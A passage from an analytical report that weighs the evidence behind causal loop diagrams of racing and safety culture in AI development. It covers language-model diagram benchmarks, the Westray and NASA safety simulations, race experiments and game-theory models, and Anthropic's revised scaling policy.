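| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Unaffected, but weak to begin with |

Consistency is the most tempting of these to rely on. If researchers repeated the earlier study of 200 AI markets in another 200, with the same arrows and the same kinds of outside influence, they would again find a slope of roughly −1.04 instead of the true −0.8. The agreement would show only that the markets work alike, though it would look like strong support.

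Under Hill's consideration about experiments, removing a suspected cause can provide evidence that it had an effect. If workers stop getting ill after a factory removes a chemical, the chemical was probably to blame. This inference can fail in a system with two stable states, where a company's culture may stay weak after the pressure from racing has gone. An investigator who saw no recovery might wrongly conclude that racing had never mattered.

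### Keeping a record for each link

A diagram shows a well-supported arrow and a guess in the same way, so the evidence has to be recorded elsewhere, most simply in a table with an entry for each arrow. The entries below are for the invented company that cancelled its review, in a scenario where a lawsuit has made some of the competitor's planning documents public.

| | Racing → safety culture (−) | Safety culture → racing (−) |
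|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Managers cancel a review to match a competitor's date, and staff learn that dates come first | Without the review the company releases sooner, and the competitor brings its next launch forward |
| Evidence | A memo from the chief executive | Two former employees' accounts; no mention of the early release in the competitor's plans |
| Delay | Weeks for the review, probably years for staff habits | A few months |
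| Confidence | 0.91 that the launch caused the cancellation; lower that the culture changed | 0.42 |
| Rival explanation | The company was short of money | The competitor had already planned to move its launch |
| What would change this | An older budget that already left out the review | A plan showing that the competitor moved its date in response |

The 0.42 comes from the same calculation as before, for a search that found nothing. It gives no weight to the former employees' accounts, because both people worked for the first company and could only guess why the competitor moved.

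Splitting the confidence in the first column matters because the memo describes a review, not the culture that the arrow is about. Supporting the rest of the arrow would require evidence that staff behaved differently afterwards, for example by raising fewer concerns about the next release even though its tests had found just as many problems.

Unlike "high" and "medium", numbers such as 0.91 let two people who disagree find out whether they differ about the starting odds or about how surprising the memo is. The numbers give a false impression of precision if a reader takes them as measurements. A group that dislikes numbers can use words, as long as it still fills in the rival explanation.

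At half an hour per arrow, a record like this would take 72 hours for the diagram of veterans' care, which has 144 arrows. It makes sense to begin with the arrows in the most important loops, since a loop disappears if any one of its arrows is wrong.

### Language models as diagram builders

Language models can read a report and draw a causal loop diagram in under a minute. They are good at finding the causal claims in a text, but it is less clear how well they judge which claims belong in the diagram.

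Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, reported in May on tests of seven AI models from Google and Anthropic. BEAMS, a University at Buffalo project, measures how well AI tools build and explain causal models. In 24 of the tests, the tool had to translate plain sentences into signed arrows. The sentences used made-up nouns, so the tool couldn't rely on what it already knew. The AI models scored between 83 and 100 percent.

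Three other tests examined causal reasoning. The tool read a short background text about a real situation, such as a pandemic or a change in an organisation, and drew a diagram of it. Experts had listed groups of variables and arrows that any good diagram should include, and the tool failed if it missed one or got a sign wrong. Scores ranged from 0 to 33 percent, so each model passed at most one test.

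The high scores don't show that a tool can tell correlation from causation, because the translation tests contain no misleading correlations. A tool that would turn a sentence like "responsibility was linked to silos" into an arrow would lose no marks. The causal reasoning tests ignore extra arrows, so a tool could pass them while adding many false ones.

The low scores are not very informative either, because a model that could pass half of all such tests would fail all three about one time in eight. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran the same tests on a wider range of models in April and warned that three tests were too few for firm conclusions. In that run, OpenAI's o4-mini and the open model Kimi K2.5 each passed two. Results also depended on the task. When Metcalf and Schoenberg had their seven models build simulations instead of diagrams, each passed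 one or two of the three causal reasoning tests for that format.

Leitch also asked models to add new links to an existing diagram while keeping everything already in it. Several of the open models he ran on his own computer dropped earlier arrows and added unsupported ones to close loops that the text only suggested. People looking for loops make the same mistake, but a model can repeat it in hundreds of diagrams before anyone notices.

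Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a more realistic task in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* They collected 292 academic papers that each contained a causal loop diagram or similar causal graph, removed the diagram and explicit references to it, and asked ten models to reconstruct it from the text. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.535 out of 1. The score combines the share of a model's variables and arrows that were valid with the share of the original diagram it recovered.

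When a model connected the right two variables, it reversed the arrow less than 1.1 percent of the time. The models' main difficulty was choosing which arrows to include. Between 85 and 90 percent of the arrows they drew had some support in the text, but only 17 to 33 percent matched an arrow in the published diagram.

Some mismatches with the published diagram aren't the model's mistake. On average, about 12 percent of the diagram's variables don't appear in the paper's text. The diagram also records the researchers' beliefs, so a model that disagrees with it could occasionally be right. For the same reason, the low rate of reversed arrows shows only that models reproduce the direction the researchers believed in, and a model would have to repeat any arrow they had backwards to get a perfect score.

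Metcalf and Schoenberg were still presenting the same BEAMS scores at a conference in July 2026, but developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the range of 0 to 33 percent probably understates what the newest models can do. *CausalDS* (2026) tests a related skill, whether AI agents can reason about causes from data in invented scenarios without seeing the true causal structure. According to AI Accelerator Institute's *The causality test that humbled six AI agents*, inventing the scenarios prevents a model from scoring well just by recalling a familiar example. But analysing a dataset is a different task from deciding which of an official's remarks supports an arrow. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey published in September, cautions that good benchmark results may not carry over to real cases, where the evidence is scattered across several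 long and changing sources.

For now, models are most useful for the laborious parts. A model can go through thousands of pages of minutes and list every causal sentence with its verb and page number, and people can then decide which sentences become arrows. People can also use models to criticise a draft. In the BEAMS tests, the same seven models identified and explained errors in a simulation model 71 to 100 percent of the time when someone asked them to discuss it. Those were errors in the simulation's formulation, which are easier to recognise than a plausible arrow pointing the wrong way. Even so, asking a model to argue for the reverse of every arrow takes almost no effort, and the people who drew the diagram are unlikely to do it themselves.

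## Published risk models built on feedback loops

Published risk models differ widely in how much evidence accompanies their arrows and in how they were tested. Many examples come from industrial safety. In *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement*, Shire, Jun and Robinson reviewed forty studies that apply system dynamics to safety. Two system dynamics models, one of a Canadian coal mine and one of NASA, describe how production pressure erodes an organisation's attention to safety.

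### Pressure from failure and pressure from success

The Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia exploded on 9 May 1992, after about a year of operation, and 26 miners died. Cooke (2001), in *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster*, simulated the mine as a system driven by its sales contract. A local power company had to pay for up to 275,000 tonnes of coal a year whether or not it needed them, but it owed nothing for coal that the mine failed to deliver. The main loop is:

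drive to produce —(−)→ managers' commitment to safety —(−)→ incidents —(−)→ mine capacity —(−)→ order backlog —(+)→ drive to produce

The loop has four minus links, so it is reinforcing. Managers who have fallen behind on orders push for coal and neglect safety. Roof falls and other incidents then reduce the mine's capacity, and the managers fall further behind. The full diagram has eleven loops, four of them reinforcing. In another reinforcing loop, incidents drive away experienced miners, and the novices who replace them take more risks. In one of the balancing loops, managers take more care when incidents frighten them and turn their attention elsewhere when they see few incidents.

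The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) diagrams how safety at NASA had eroded. In one loop, meeting launch targets raises expectations, which increase the pressure to launch more often. This pressure, together with budget cuts, lowers the priority of safety work. In another, safety staff fix problems, the programme comes to look safe, and managers grow complacent and cut safety staff. Each cut seems harmless because an accident may be years away.

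In the Westray model, pressure rises when targets are missed, whereas in the NASA model it rises when they are met. Both could be right, because a mine that sells by the tonne and an agency with a launch schedule have different reasons to hurry. Anyone using one of these causal links in a model of another industry would need to find out which applies there. Both models deal mainly with loops inside a single organisation, and neither includes a rival that speeds up in response.

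### What the arrows rest on

Cooke took most of his safety arrows from the report of the public inquiry, led by Justice Peter Richard, and from two books about the disaster. Some arrows have quite specific support. Richard found that managers had put production ahead of safety. Incidents clearly reduced capacity, because in March 1992 unsafe ground forced miners to abandon a whole section of the mine. Experienced miners did leave, and by late 1991 only 15 of the 70 miners had coal-mining certificates. For the general claim that incidents make workers leave, Cooke also cites a 1981 study that found more absenteeism at plants with more injuries and illness, though absenteeism is different from quitting.

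The arrow that closes the main loop has weaker support. In the equations, the drive to produce is the weekly production target, which rises when orders pile up. A backlog 11,000 tonnes above normal adds 1,375 tonnes a week to the target, or 25 percent of the contracted 5,500. This increase follows from how the target is defined, and doesn't establish that each loss made the managers care less about safety. According to the inquiry, the company was taking shortcuts from the start to get the mine into production. If its managers put production first from the day the mine opened, production pressure affected safety, but there may have been no feedback loop.

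Inquiries also have to assign blame. Tucker, in *The Westray Mine Disaster and its Aftermath*, argues that people use causal claims as instruments, because moral, legal and political responsibility depends on them. Some witnesses at the Westray inquiry blamed the miners, but Richard rejected this and blamed management and the inspectors. He may well have been right, but a modeller who takes arrows from his report also adopts his judgement about who was to blame.

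For the NASA model, Dulac and colleagues drew on Leveson's long association with the agency, interviews with current and former employees, books and accident reports. They offer detailed documentation on request, but their paper lists sources only for the model as a whole, so a reader can't tell which source supports which arrow. *Self evaluation tool*, a safety exercise from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), supports the complacency arrow by describing how shuttle managers came to believe that foam strikes were harmless because no earlier strike had caused a disaster. However, it isn't independent evidence, because it relies on the official Columbia investigation, which the modellers also used.

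### What the safety simulations found

Cooke first checked that his model behaved sensibly in extreme conditions. In one run, the mine started with a single miner and never had an incident. Managers hired as fast as they could, saw no reason to train anyone and ended up with 85 miners. When he added one incident every ten weeks, the managers trained miners and needed only 69.

His main runs differ in how many incidents the mine starts with, how much capacity each incident destroys, and how strongly the drive to produce reduces commitment to safety.

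| Run | Starting assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal losses | 1 incident a week, each costing 1% of capacity | Managers control the backlog within a year, but incidents fluctuate for several years |
| High losses | 4 a week, each costing 5% | Capacity falls to a third within a year, and incidents grow until the simulation stops |
| High losses, somewhat weaker link | The same, with an exponent of 0.3 | Incidents swing between 15 and 50 a week, with a period of about 150 weeks |
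| High losses, "safety first" | The same, with an exponent of 0.01 | Incidents return to 4 a week after about 900 weeks |

The exponent sets the strength of the link from the drive to produce to managers' commitment. Cooke modelled many links as power laws and considered an exponent of 0.4 reasonable. With that value, doubling the cause would reduce the effect by 24 percent, compared with 19 percent for an exponent of 0.3 and less than 1 percent for 0.01. Nobody has measured the exponent at Westray or anywhere else, yet a fairly small change in it switches the model from runaway growth to endless oscillation.

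The high-loss run also begins with incidents destroying 20 percent of the mine's capacity every week, before any rebuilding, compared with 1 percent in the normal run. Cooke expected that Westray had been like this, but he calls the size of the losses extreme. The model doesn't include the explosion, and he treats runaway growth in incidents as its equivalent.

The Westray simulation shows that the loop *could* have produced the disaster. Cooke and Rohleder (2005) similarly write in *A Conceptual Model of Operational Risk* that the same production system can run safely or end in disaster, depending on the parameters. The Westray model leaves out geology, although the coal seam had already killed more than 650 people before anyone proposed the mine. Cooke admits it could be argued that no amount of commitment to safety would have prevented the explosion.

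The first NASA simulation produced slow oscillations, with risk building up unnoticed during the successful years. Dulac and colleagues concluded that managers should examine safety most carefully when a programme seems to be going very well. They then built a larger model in nine parts and tested each part separately with its important feedback removed. For example, without budget or schedule pressure, the part that allocates money to safety should keep that funding constant.

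NASA asked them to use this approach to help assess its new Independent Technical Authority, a body of engineers meant to make safety decisions independently of project budgets and schedules. They ran the model 200 times, varying the settings that described the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, it quickly gained credibility, then lost it, and serious accidents became frequent.

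This doesn't mean the chance of success was 75 percent, because nobody knew how likely each combination of settings was. All 200 runs also used the same arrows. Varying the numbers is a good way to test whether a conclusion depends on them, but it can't reveal a missing or backwards arrow.

One loop in the NASA model changes from balancing to reinforcing partway through a run. When more incidents need investigating, the authority's staff at first investigate faster, which keeps the number of open cases down. Once they have more work than they can handle, each extra case slows them down and open cases pile up. The effect of workload on the rate at which staff close cases therefore has no fixed sign.

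The simulations also produced possible warning signs for NASA to watch. Waivers, which are permissions to skip a requirement, piled up only once risk was already rising fast, although engineers often treat their accumulation as a sign of danger. The number of open investigations rose earlier. Another promising sign was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers. Someone could check these predictions against NASA's records, and Dulac and colleagues write that the indicators still needed evaluating on the real system. Simulated indicators alone can't settle the hypothesis the researchers had set out to test in the project's *Phase1 Final Report*, that people can model and engineer safety culture just like a physical system.

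### Looking for published evidence on every link

In 2021, Richards, Lupton and Allwood published a causal loop diagram of how climate change could lead to societal collapse through food insecurity. They wanted to support each link with modern data, but no modern society has collapsed by their definition, a lasting loss of population, identity or institutional complexity. They looked instead for studies of starvation, deaths in conflict and emigration, all of which reduce a society's population. Richards returned to the subject in a thesis, *Reframing global warming for better risk management*.

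The researchers reviewed about 3,000 publications and kept 41, of which 40 were peer-reviewed articles and one was a book. All 41 used data on the period since 1990 and mainly examined this pathway. Twenty were about conflict, twelve about emigration and nine about starvation. The researchers drew a small diagram for each study and marked whether the study's own analysis supported each link, its authors had only hypothesised it, or it came from other material such as the literature review.

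The 41 small diagrams had about 950 variables and 1,150 links in total. The researchers merged them into a single diagram with 39 variables and 105 links. A thicker arrow means that more studies examined the link, and the arrow's colour shows their methods. The colours show, for example, that the evidence on food insecurity and conflict is mostly statistical, while the evidence on food insecurity and migration comes mostly from interviews and surveys.

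A thick arrow doesn't necessarily represent a strong or well-established effect. When studies disagreed about a relationship, the researchers used the version that more of them supported, so a relationship shown with a thick arrow may still be disputed. A thin arrow may only mean that few of the chosen studies looked at the relationship. For example, nobody doubts that fertility affects births, but that arrow is thin because the researchers searched for studies about food.

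Merging also counted some studies as evidence for links they had not tested. If a study linked international food prices directly to conflict, the researchers routed that link through national food prices, access to food and food insecurity. This thickened all four arrows along the route, even if the study had measured none of the three factors in between.

The loops have less evidence than the individual links. Software counted about 32,000 feedback loops in the merged diagram, but these were formed by joining links from different studies, not observed as whole loops. One arrow in a loop might come from interviews with African households and the next from global trade data, so the whole loop may not operate in any one country. The researchers also found no study connecting starvation, conflict deaths or emigration to collapse. They didn't simulate the diagram, and they present it as a guide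 to where evidence exists and a starting point for later models.

### Feedback between AI and its regulators

Models of AI governance have much less data to draw on. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) illustrate causal mapping with a map that Losi drew in 2023 to identify feedback loops in AI regulation. In causal mapping, a group brainstorms events, draws arrows between them and looks for loops and other patterns. Koessler and Schuett highlight one relationship in Losi's map, that ineffective regulation may reduce support for new regulation, but they give no evidence for it and report no test. They recommend causal mapping to AI companies because it is fairly quick and reveals interactions that a list of risks would miss, but they note that it doesn't normally show how likely events are.

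Losi's arrow could belong to a reinforcing or a balancing loop. If weak rules fail and lawmakers then lose interest in replacing them, the rules stay, keep failing and lose still more support, which makes the loop reinforcing. But if the failure leads to a scandal and the public demands stricter rules, the loop is balancing. Opinion polls from before and after a well-publicised failure would help show which response is stronger.

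*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* is a simulation that Will Petillo and three co-authors built at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in 2026. They began by writing "causal stories", plain descriptions of the feedback they believed was at work. Some of the team then searched the literature for evidence for and against these stories, while others turned them into diagrams. They included a variable only if it helped to complete a loop in a story with some research behind it.

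In one reinforcing loop, more capable AI speeds up the research that produces still more capable AI. In another, the economy's growing dependence on AI leads to funding for lobbying against a pause, which lets development continue. The main balancing loop, described earlier, runs from harm to public anger to regulation. Each step weakens and delays the response, so the team concluded that measures that shorten a step could matter more than they seem to. Transparency laws, for example, might help a government respond sooner to an incident. Politicians could also offset some of the weakening by acting more strongly than voters demand.

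### When limits catch up with capacity

The team also built a much smaller model of what it takes to stop a process that feeds on itself. It has a capacity, such as the capability of AI, and a limiter, such as regulation. The gap between them prompts people to add limits. Capacity levels off only if the gap turns into new limits at a faster rate than capacity accelerates. A simple pair of equations behaves in this way. With C for capacity and L for limits,

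dC/dt = a(C − L),  dL/dt = k(C − L).

Here a is the rate at which capacity accelerates and k is the rate at which the gap turns into limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap changes at the rate (a − k)(C − L). If k is smaller than a, the gap and capacity both grow exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity rises in a straight line. If k is larger, the gap closes and capacity stops growing. As with loop gain, the signs of the arrows are the same in all three cases.

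Capacity may still level off too high, though. If there are no limits at the start, it ends up at k/(k − a) times its initial value. The table shows the final capacity when the initial value is 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a level that people want to avoid.

| k divided by a | What capacity does | Final capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Grows exponentially | None |
| 1 | Grows in a straight line | None |
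| 1.1 | Levels off | 2.2 |
| 1.25 | Levels off | 1.0 |
| 2 | Levels off | 0.4 |

If k is only 10 percent larger than a, capacity stops growing, but at more than twice the level to avoid. Capacity stays below that level only if k is more than 25 percent larger than a.

These equations also assume that people respond to the gap immediately. Suppose a is 0.5 per year, k is 1 per year, and new limits depend on the gap at some earlier time. If that delay is longer than about 1.2 years, the gap swings more and more widely between too few limits and too many. The larger AI Safety Camp model has delays at several steps between harm and regulation, so a response that would be fast enough without delays might still come too late.

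### Do numbers from 0 to 1 mislead?

The larger model puts its variables on a scale from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full AGI, where many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. A common objection to such models is that precise numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. For example, two people could read the same laws and rate a country's regulation at 0.2 and 0.6, and there would be no way to measure which rating was more accurate.

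The choice of scale can also change the result. Subtracting limits from capacity assumes that one unit of limits holds back one unit of capacity. If it holds back only half a unit, the gap becomes C − L/2, and capacity levels off only if k is more than twice a. Nobody knows how many units of regulation cancel a unit of AI capability, or whether the question makes sense.

Petillo and his co-authors reply that building the model had the opposite effect on them. Having to turn their assumptions into calculations made the unexamined ones hard to ignore, and they became aware of more things they didn't know. They regard the model as covering one specific part of a much larger subject and invite people who disagree with it to change the settings or the arrows.

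That answer works for the people who build a model, but it helps a reader much less, because the reader sees only the finished graph and hasn't been through those arguments. For instance, the team had to think about replacing rare, headline-making disasters with a steady "incident rate" in the model, but a reader sees only a smooth curve.

Sensitivity analysis, which varies the settings to see whether the conclusions hold, would show readers some of the missing uncertainty. The team calls it the natural next step but lacked the time and suitable tools to do it. They use the simulation mainly to check consistency, and reconsider the logic behind any implausible outcome.

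A check like this catches real errors, but it can also lead modellers to remove a surprising result that is correct. A modeller as puzzled as the players in Sterman's machinery experiment might have deleted the loop that widened the shortage, believing it was an error. Once a team has revised a model until its results seem plausible, their plausibility is no longer evidence that the model is right.

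### Evidence for a link and a plausible story

| Model | What the evidence is attached to | How the makers tested the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Westray | Many of the arrows, mostly from one inquiry | Extreme conditions and a few scenarios |
| NASA | The model as a whole | Separate tests of its parts, then 200 runs |
| Climate and collapse | Each arrow | No simulation |
| Losi's map of AI regulation | None reported | None reported |
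| AI Safety Camp | Each causal story | Whether the results seemed plausible |

The climate diagram most clearly separates the evidence for each link from the appeal of the whole story. It shows how many studies support each arrow, so a reader can reject one and keep the rest. In the AI Safety Camp model, research that supports a story may support only some of its arrows, and the model can include the others just because the arrows around them have support.

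Cooke cites evidence for many of the individual arrows in the Westray model, but he also defends the model by saying that his students invariably come up with a similar structure when they discuss the case. The students were working from accounts of a disaster whose lesson was already clear. Their agreement suggests that the story is easy to recognise, but a wrong story can also be easy to recognise.

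A simulation that ends in disaster does not confirm every arrow in it. One way to test the arrows is to weaken them one at a time. If the disaster still happens without an arrow, it is no evidence for that arrow. When Cooke weakened the effect of the drive to produce on managers' commitment, the mine recovered in the simulation. His explanation depends heavily on that link, so it is the one most worth checking, perhaps by comparing the mine's monthly shortfalls in output with dated records of the safety inspections its managers skipped.

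## Evidence on whether racing and weak safety culture feed each other

There is much more evidence that racing makes developers less careful than that a weak safety culture speeds up a race. Most of it concerns single choices, written policies or accidents, which are easier to observe than an organisation's habits and attitudes.

### An experiment with a simulated race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person ran a company racing against their partner's. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

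Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round, but they created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

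Players still have a strong incentive to take some risk even when the maximum risk of losing everything is 90 percent. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe gets 9 points from the rounds and half of the 100-point prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses unsafe development just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with a 10 percent risk of losing everything, and so can expect about 99 points. A player who always chooses unsafe development can expect only about 12.

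The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. From the second round on, people in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they raced either.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after earlier participants didn't behave as the model predicted. People in that group chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than people in either of the other groups. But 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The differences between the groups aren't statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

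The findings about rivals and falling behind are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the registered hypotheses had failed. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The rival's choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by between 1.8 and 2.4, depending on the regression. That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to between 65 and 70 percent.

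The type of analysis the researchers had registered gives a smaller effect, from 50 to 57 percent, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). It allows each pair its own baseline, as a random intercept does for firms. Some pairs played less safely than others throughout, which can make two similar players look as if they were responding to each other. But a pair may also have ended up with a high baseline because its members kept responding to each other.

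The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version, the increase was slightly smaller and not statistically significant. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again.

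The experiment also can't show the effect of racing itself, because every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize. Testing that would take another group with no rival or a smaller prize, and the paper lists the lack of one as a limitation. The experiment doesn't measure safety culture either, since a session lasted about 20 minutes and the companies had no staff. Its most useful result for the diagram suggests a link between firms, where one developer's unsafe choice can prompt another's. But the unsafe option was also faster, so the experiment can't show whether players were reacting to their rival's carelessness or speed.

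### What race models derive from their assumptions

A formal race model specifies the choices and payoffs of competing developers, which lets researchers work out what each would do in its own interest. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used one in 2016 to show how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Such results follow from the model's assumptions, so they apply to real companies only to the extent that those assumptions match them.

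Two recent models have different results on whether danger restrains a race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to full. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

A simple case shows why a high risk can favour restraint. Suppose that the risk is λ per year whenever capability is ahead of safety, and zero otherwise. Profits grow at a rate m if both firms race at full speed, and at vm if both keep pace with safety, where v is the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed. If ρ is the rate at which firms discount future profits, then per unit of current profit,

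value of racing forever = 1/(ρ − m + λ)

value of keeping pace with safety = 1/(ρ − vm).

Keeping pace is worth more than racing if the risk λ is greater than (1 − v)m. For example, if m is 4 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed (v = 0.5), the threshold is 2 percent a year. With a discount rate of 10 percent, keeping pace is worth 12.5, while racing is worth 14.3 if the risk is 1 percent a year and 9.1 if it is 5 percent.

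Even if both firms would be better off keeping pace, each may gain by pulling ahead while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of plans that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. They find that racing is an equilibrium at low and intermediate risk and pacing is one at intermediate and high risk, so at intermediate risk the same two firms could end up doing either. Perpetual racing is not an equilibrium at high risk. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

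Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes instead that a greater danger doesn't slow the race at all. If W is the value of deploying first, L the value of coming second, p the probability of a catastrophe and D the harm it does to each side, then going first is worth W − pD and coming second is worth L − pD. The difference is W − L, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. Tan proposes changing that difference by making the developer who deploys liable for the harm or by making the winner share the prize.

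The two models differ on whether one developer's restraint reduces the total risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses stops the frontier from advancing until its rival catches up, while in Tan's, the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting gives no protection. Tan's assumption seems closer to a race with several developers near the front, and Fudenberg and Koh's to a race with a clear leader. The stage of the race may matter too. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the two sides choose before the race begins, and cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

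Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up development. In his main scenario, three racing labs go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. They would take 69 months if they followed a common rule on research that served their joint interests. However, the 18 months is an assumption Gan took from a published scenario, and he set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research.

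Gan's model barely represents the effect of safety culture on racing. Safety work takes a fixed share of each lab's computing power, and any increase comes out of what is left for customers, so a more careful lab is no slower. Forcing every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under the common rule. If one lab does slow its research, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and Gan notes that with different prizes their response might not reinforce its restraint at all. None of the three models includes a safety culture that racing can weaken.

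### How standards slipped before three disasters

Histories of organisations can show safety norms eroding slowly, which a short game and a model of rational firms leave out. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Deviance can become normal without anyone deciding to trade safety for speed, when people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they no longer see it as a violation.

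Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this drift. Pressure to produce makes safety checks look like obstacles, and past success makes them look unnecessary. Divisions between departments keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee. Before Challenger, engineers had recorded erosion of the rubber seals on the booster rockets, but every flight that survived it seemed to confirm that the shuttle was safe. Eventually, anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

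The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 are the best evidence for an effect of racing in particular. When Airbus announced its A320neo, Boeing chose to modify the existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, engineers gave the software more power and made it rely on a single sensor. Each change was judged acceptable, and Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf.

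The other two cases provide less support. NASA was trying to keep to a launch schedule, and the account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is mostly about operators who got used to working around small faults. Neither organisation was racing a commercial rival. All three cases also ended in disaster, so these histories would be the same even if nine out of ten companies under the same pressure had kept their standards. Barkett and colleagues say the cases show how the drift works, but not how often it ends in failure.

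They also accept that their evidence about AI companies, such as resignations by safety researchers and revisions to safety policies, is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it. Companies that were learning from experience would revise their policies too.

### Thin evidence for the return arrow

There is little direct evidence that a weak safety culture intensifies racing. There is some evidence that a weak culture leads to earlier releases, and some that rivals hurry in response to a release, but it comes from different cases. NASA approved launches more easily as its standards slipped, which suggests that a weak culture can bring launches forward, but no competitor sped up as a result. Boeing hurried in response to a new Airbus aircraft, but nothing in that history suggests that Airbus had launched it early by neglecting safety.

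Other industries have better data on safety culture, although not on racing. Researchers there usually survey employees about safety climate, their shared view of how much their organisation values safety. Neal and Griffin (2006), in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, surveyed hospital staff twice and compared their answers with five years of accident records. In groups with a better climate, people later became more motivated to work safely, and more motivated people later reported safer behaviour. Groups whose behaviour improved later had fewer accidents.

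*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of many studies, separating those in which injuries came before the safety climate survey from those in which they came after. Injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. A comparison that ignored this order would have mistaken some of the effect of injuries on climate for an effect of climate on injuries.

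This result matters for the diagram because the loop through incidents and regulation depends on accidents eventually strengthening safety culture. If injuries convince employees that their managers don't care about safety, accidents may make regulators stricter but weaken the culture inside the firm, which would create another reinforcing loop. But lasting differences between workplaces could explain part of the pattern, since a dangerous workplace may have both more injuries and a worse safety climate every year.

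Neither study measures competitive pressure, the timing of releases or the behaviour of rivals. A similar test of the return arrow would need regular surveys of staff at several AI companies and records of why each company moved its release dates.

### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

One well-documented decision allows limited process tracing. In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

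The policy presents this as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

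Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its announcement: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy and had pushed for it for about a year, describes it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) mainly as learning from design flaws. He saw no plausible way to achieve the security that the old policy implied within about two years without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down by about as much.

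Critics see the change as a promise broken under pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people had relied on the commitment and that breaking it will leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He quotes an observer who predicted years earlier that competition would erode such commitments. Mowshowitz still thinks admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later.

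It is also possible that Anthropic would never have paused, in which case the new policy only describes what the company would have done anyway. Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they had already thought a pause unlikely. The old policy also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival failed to match them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
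| Competition wore the commitment down | Exceptions for competition grow, and requirements loosen as they are about to take effect | The escape clause became broader in October 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard in the same month that it activated it |
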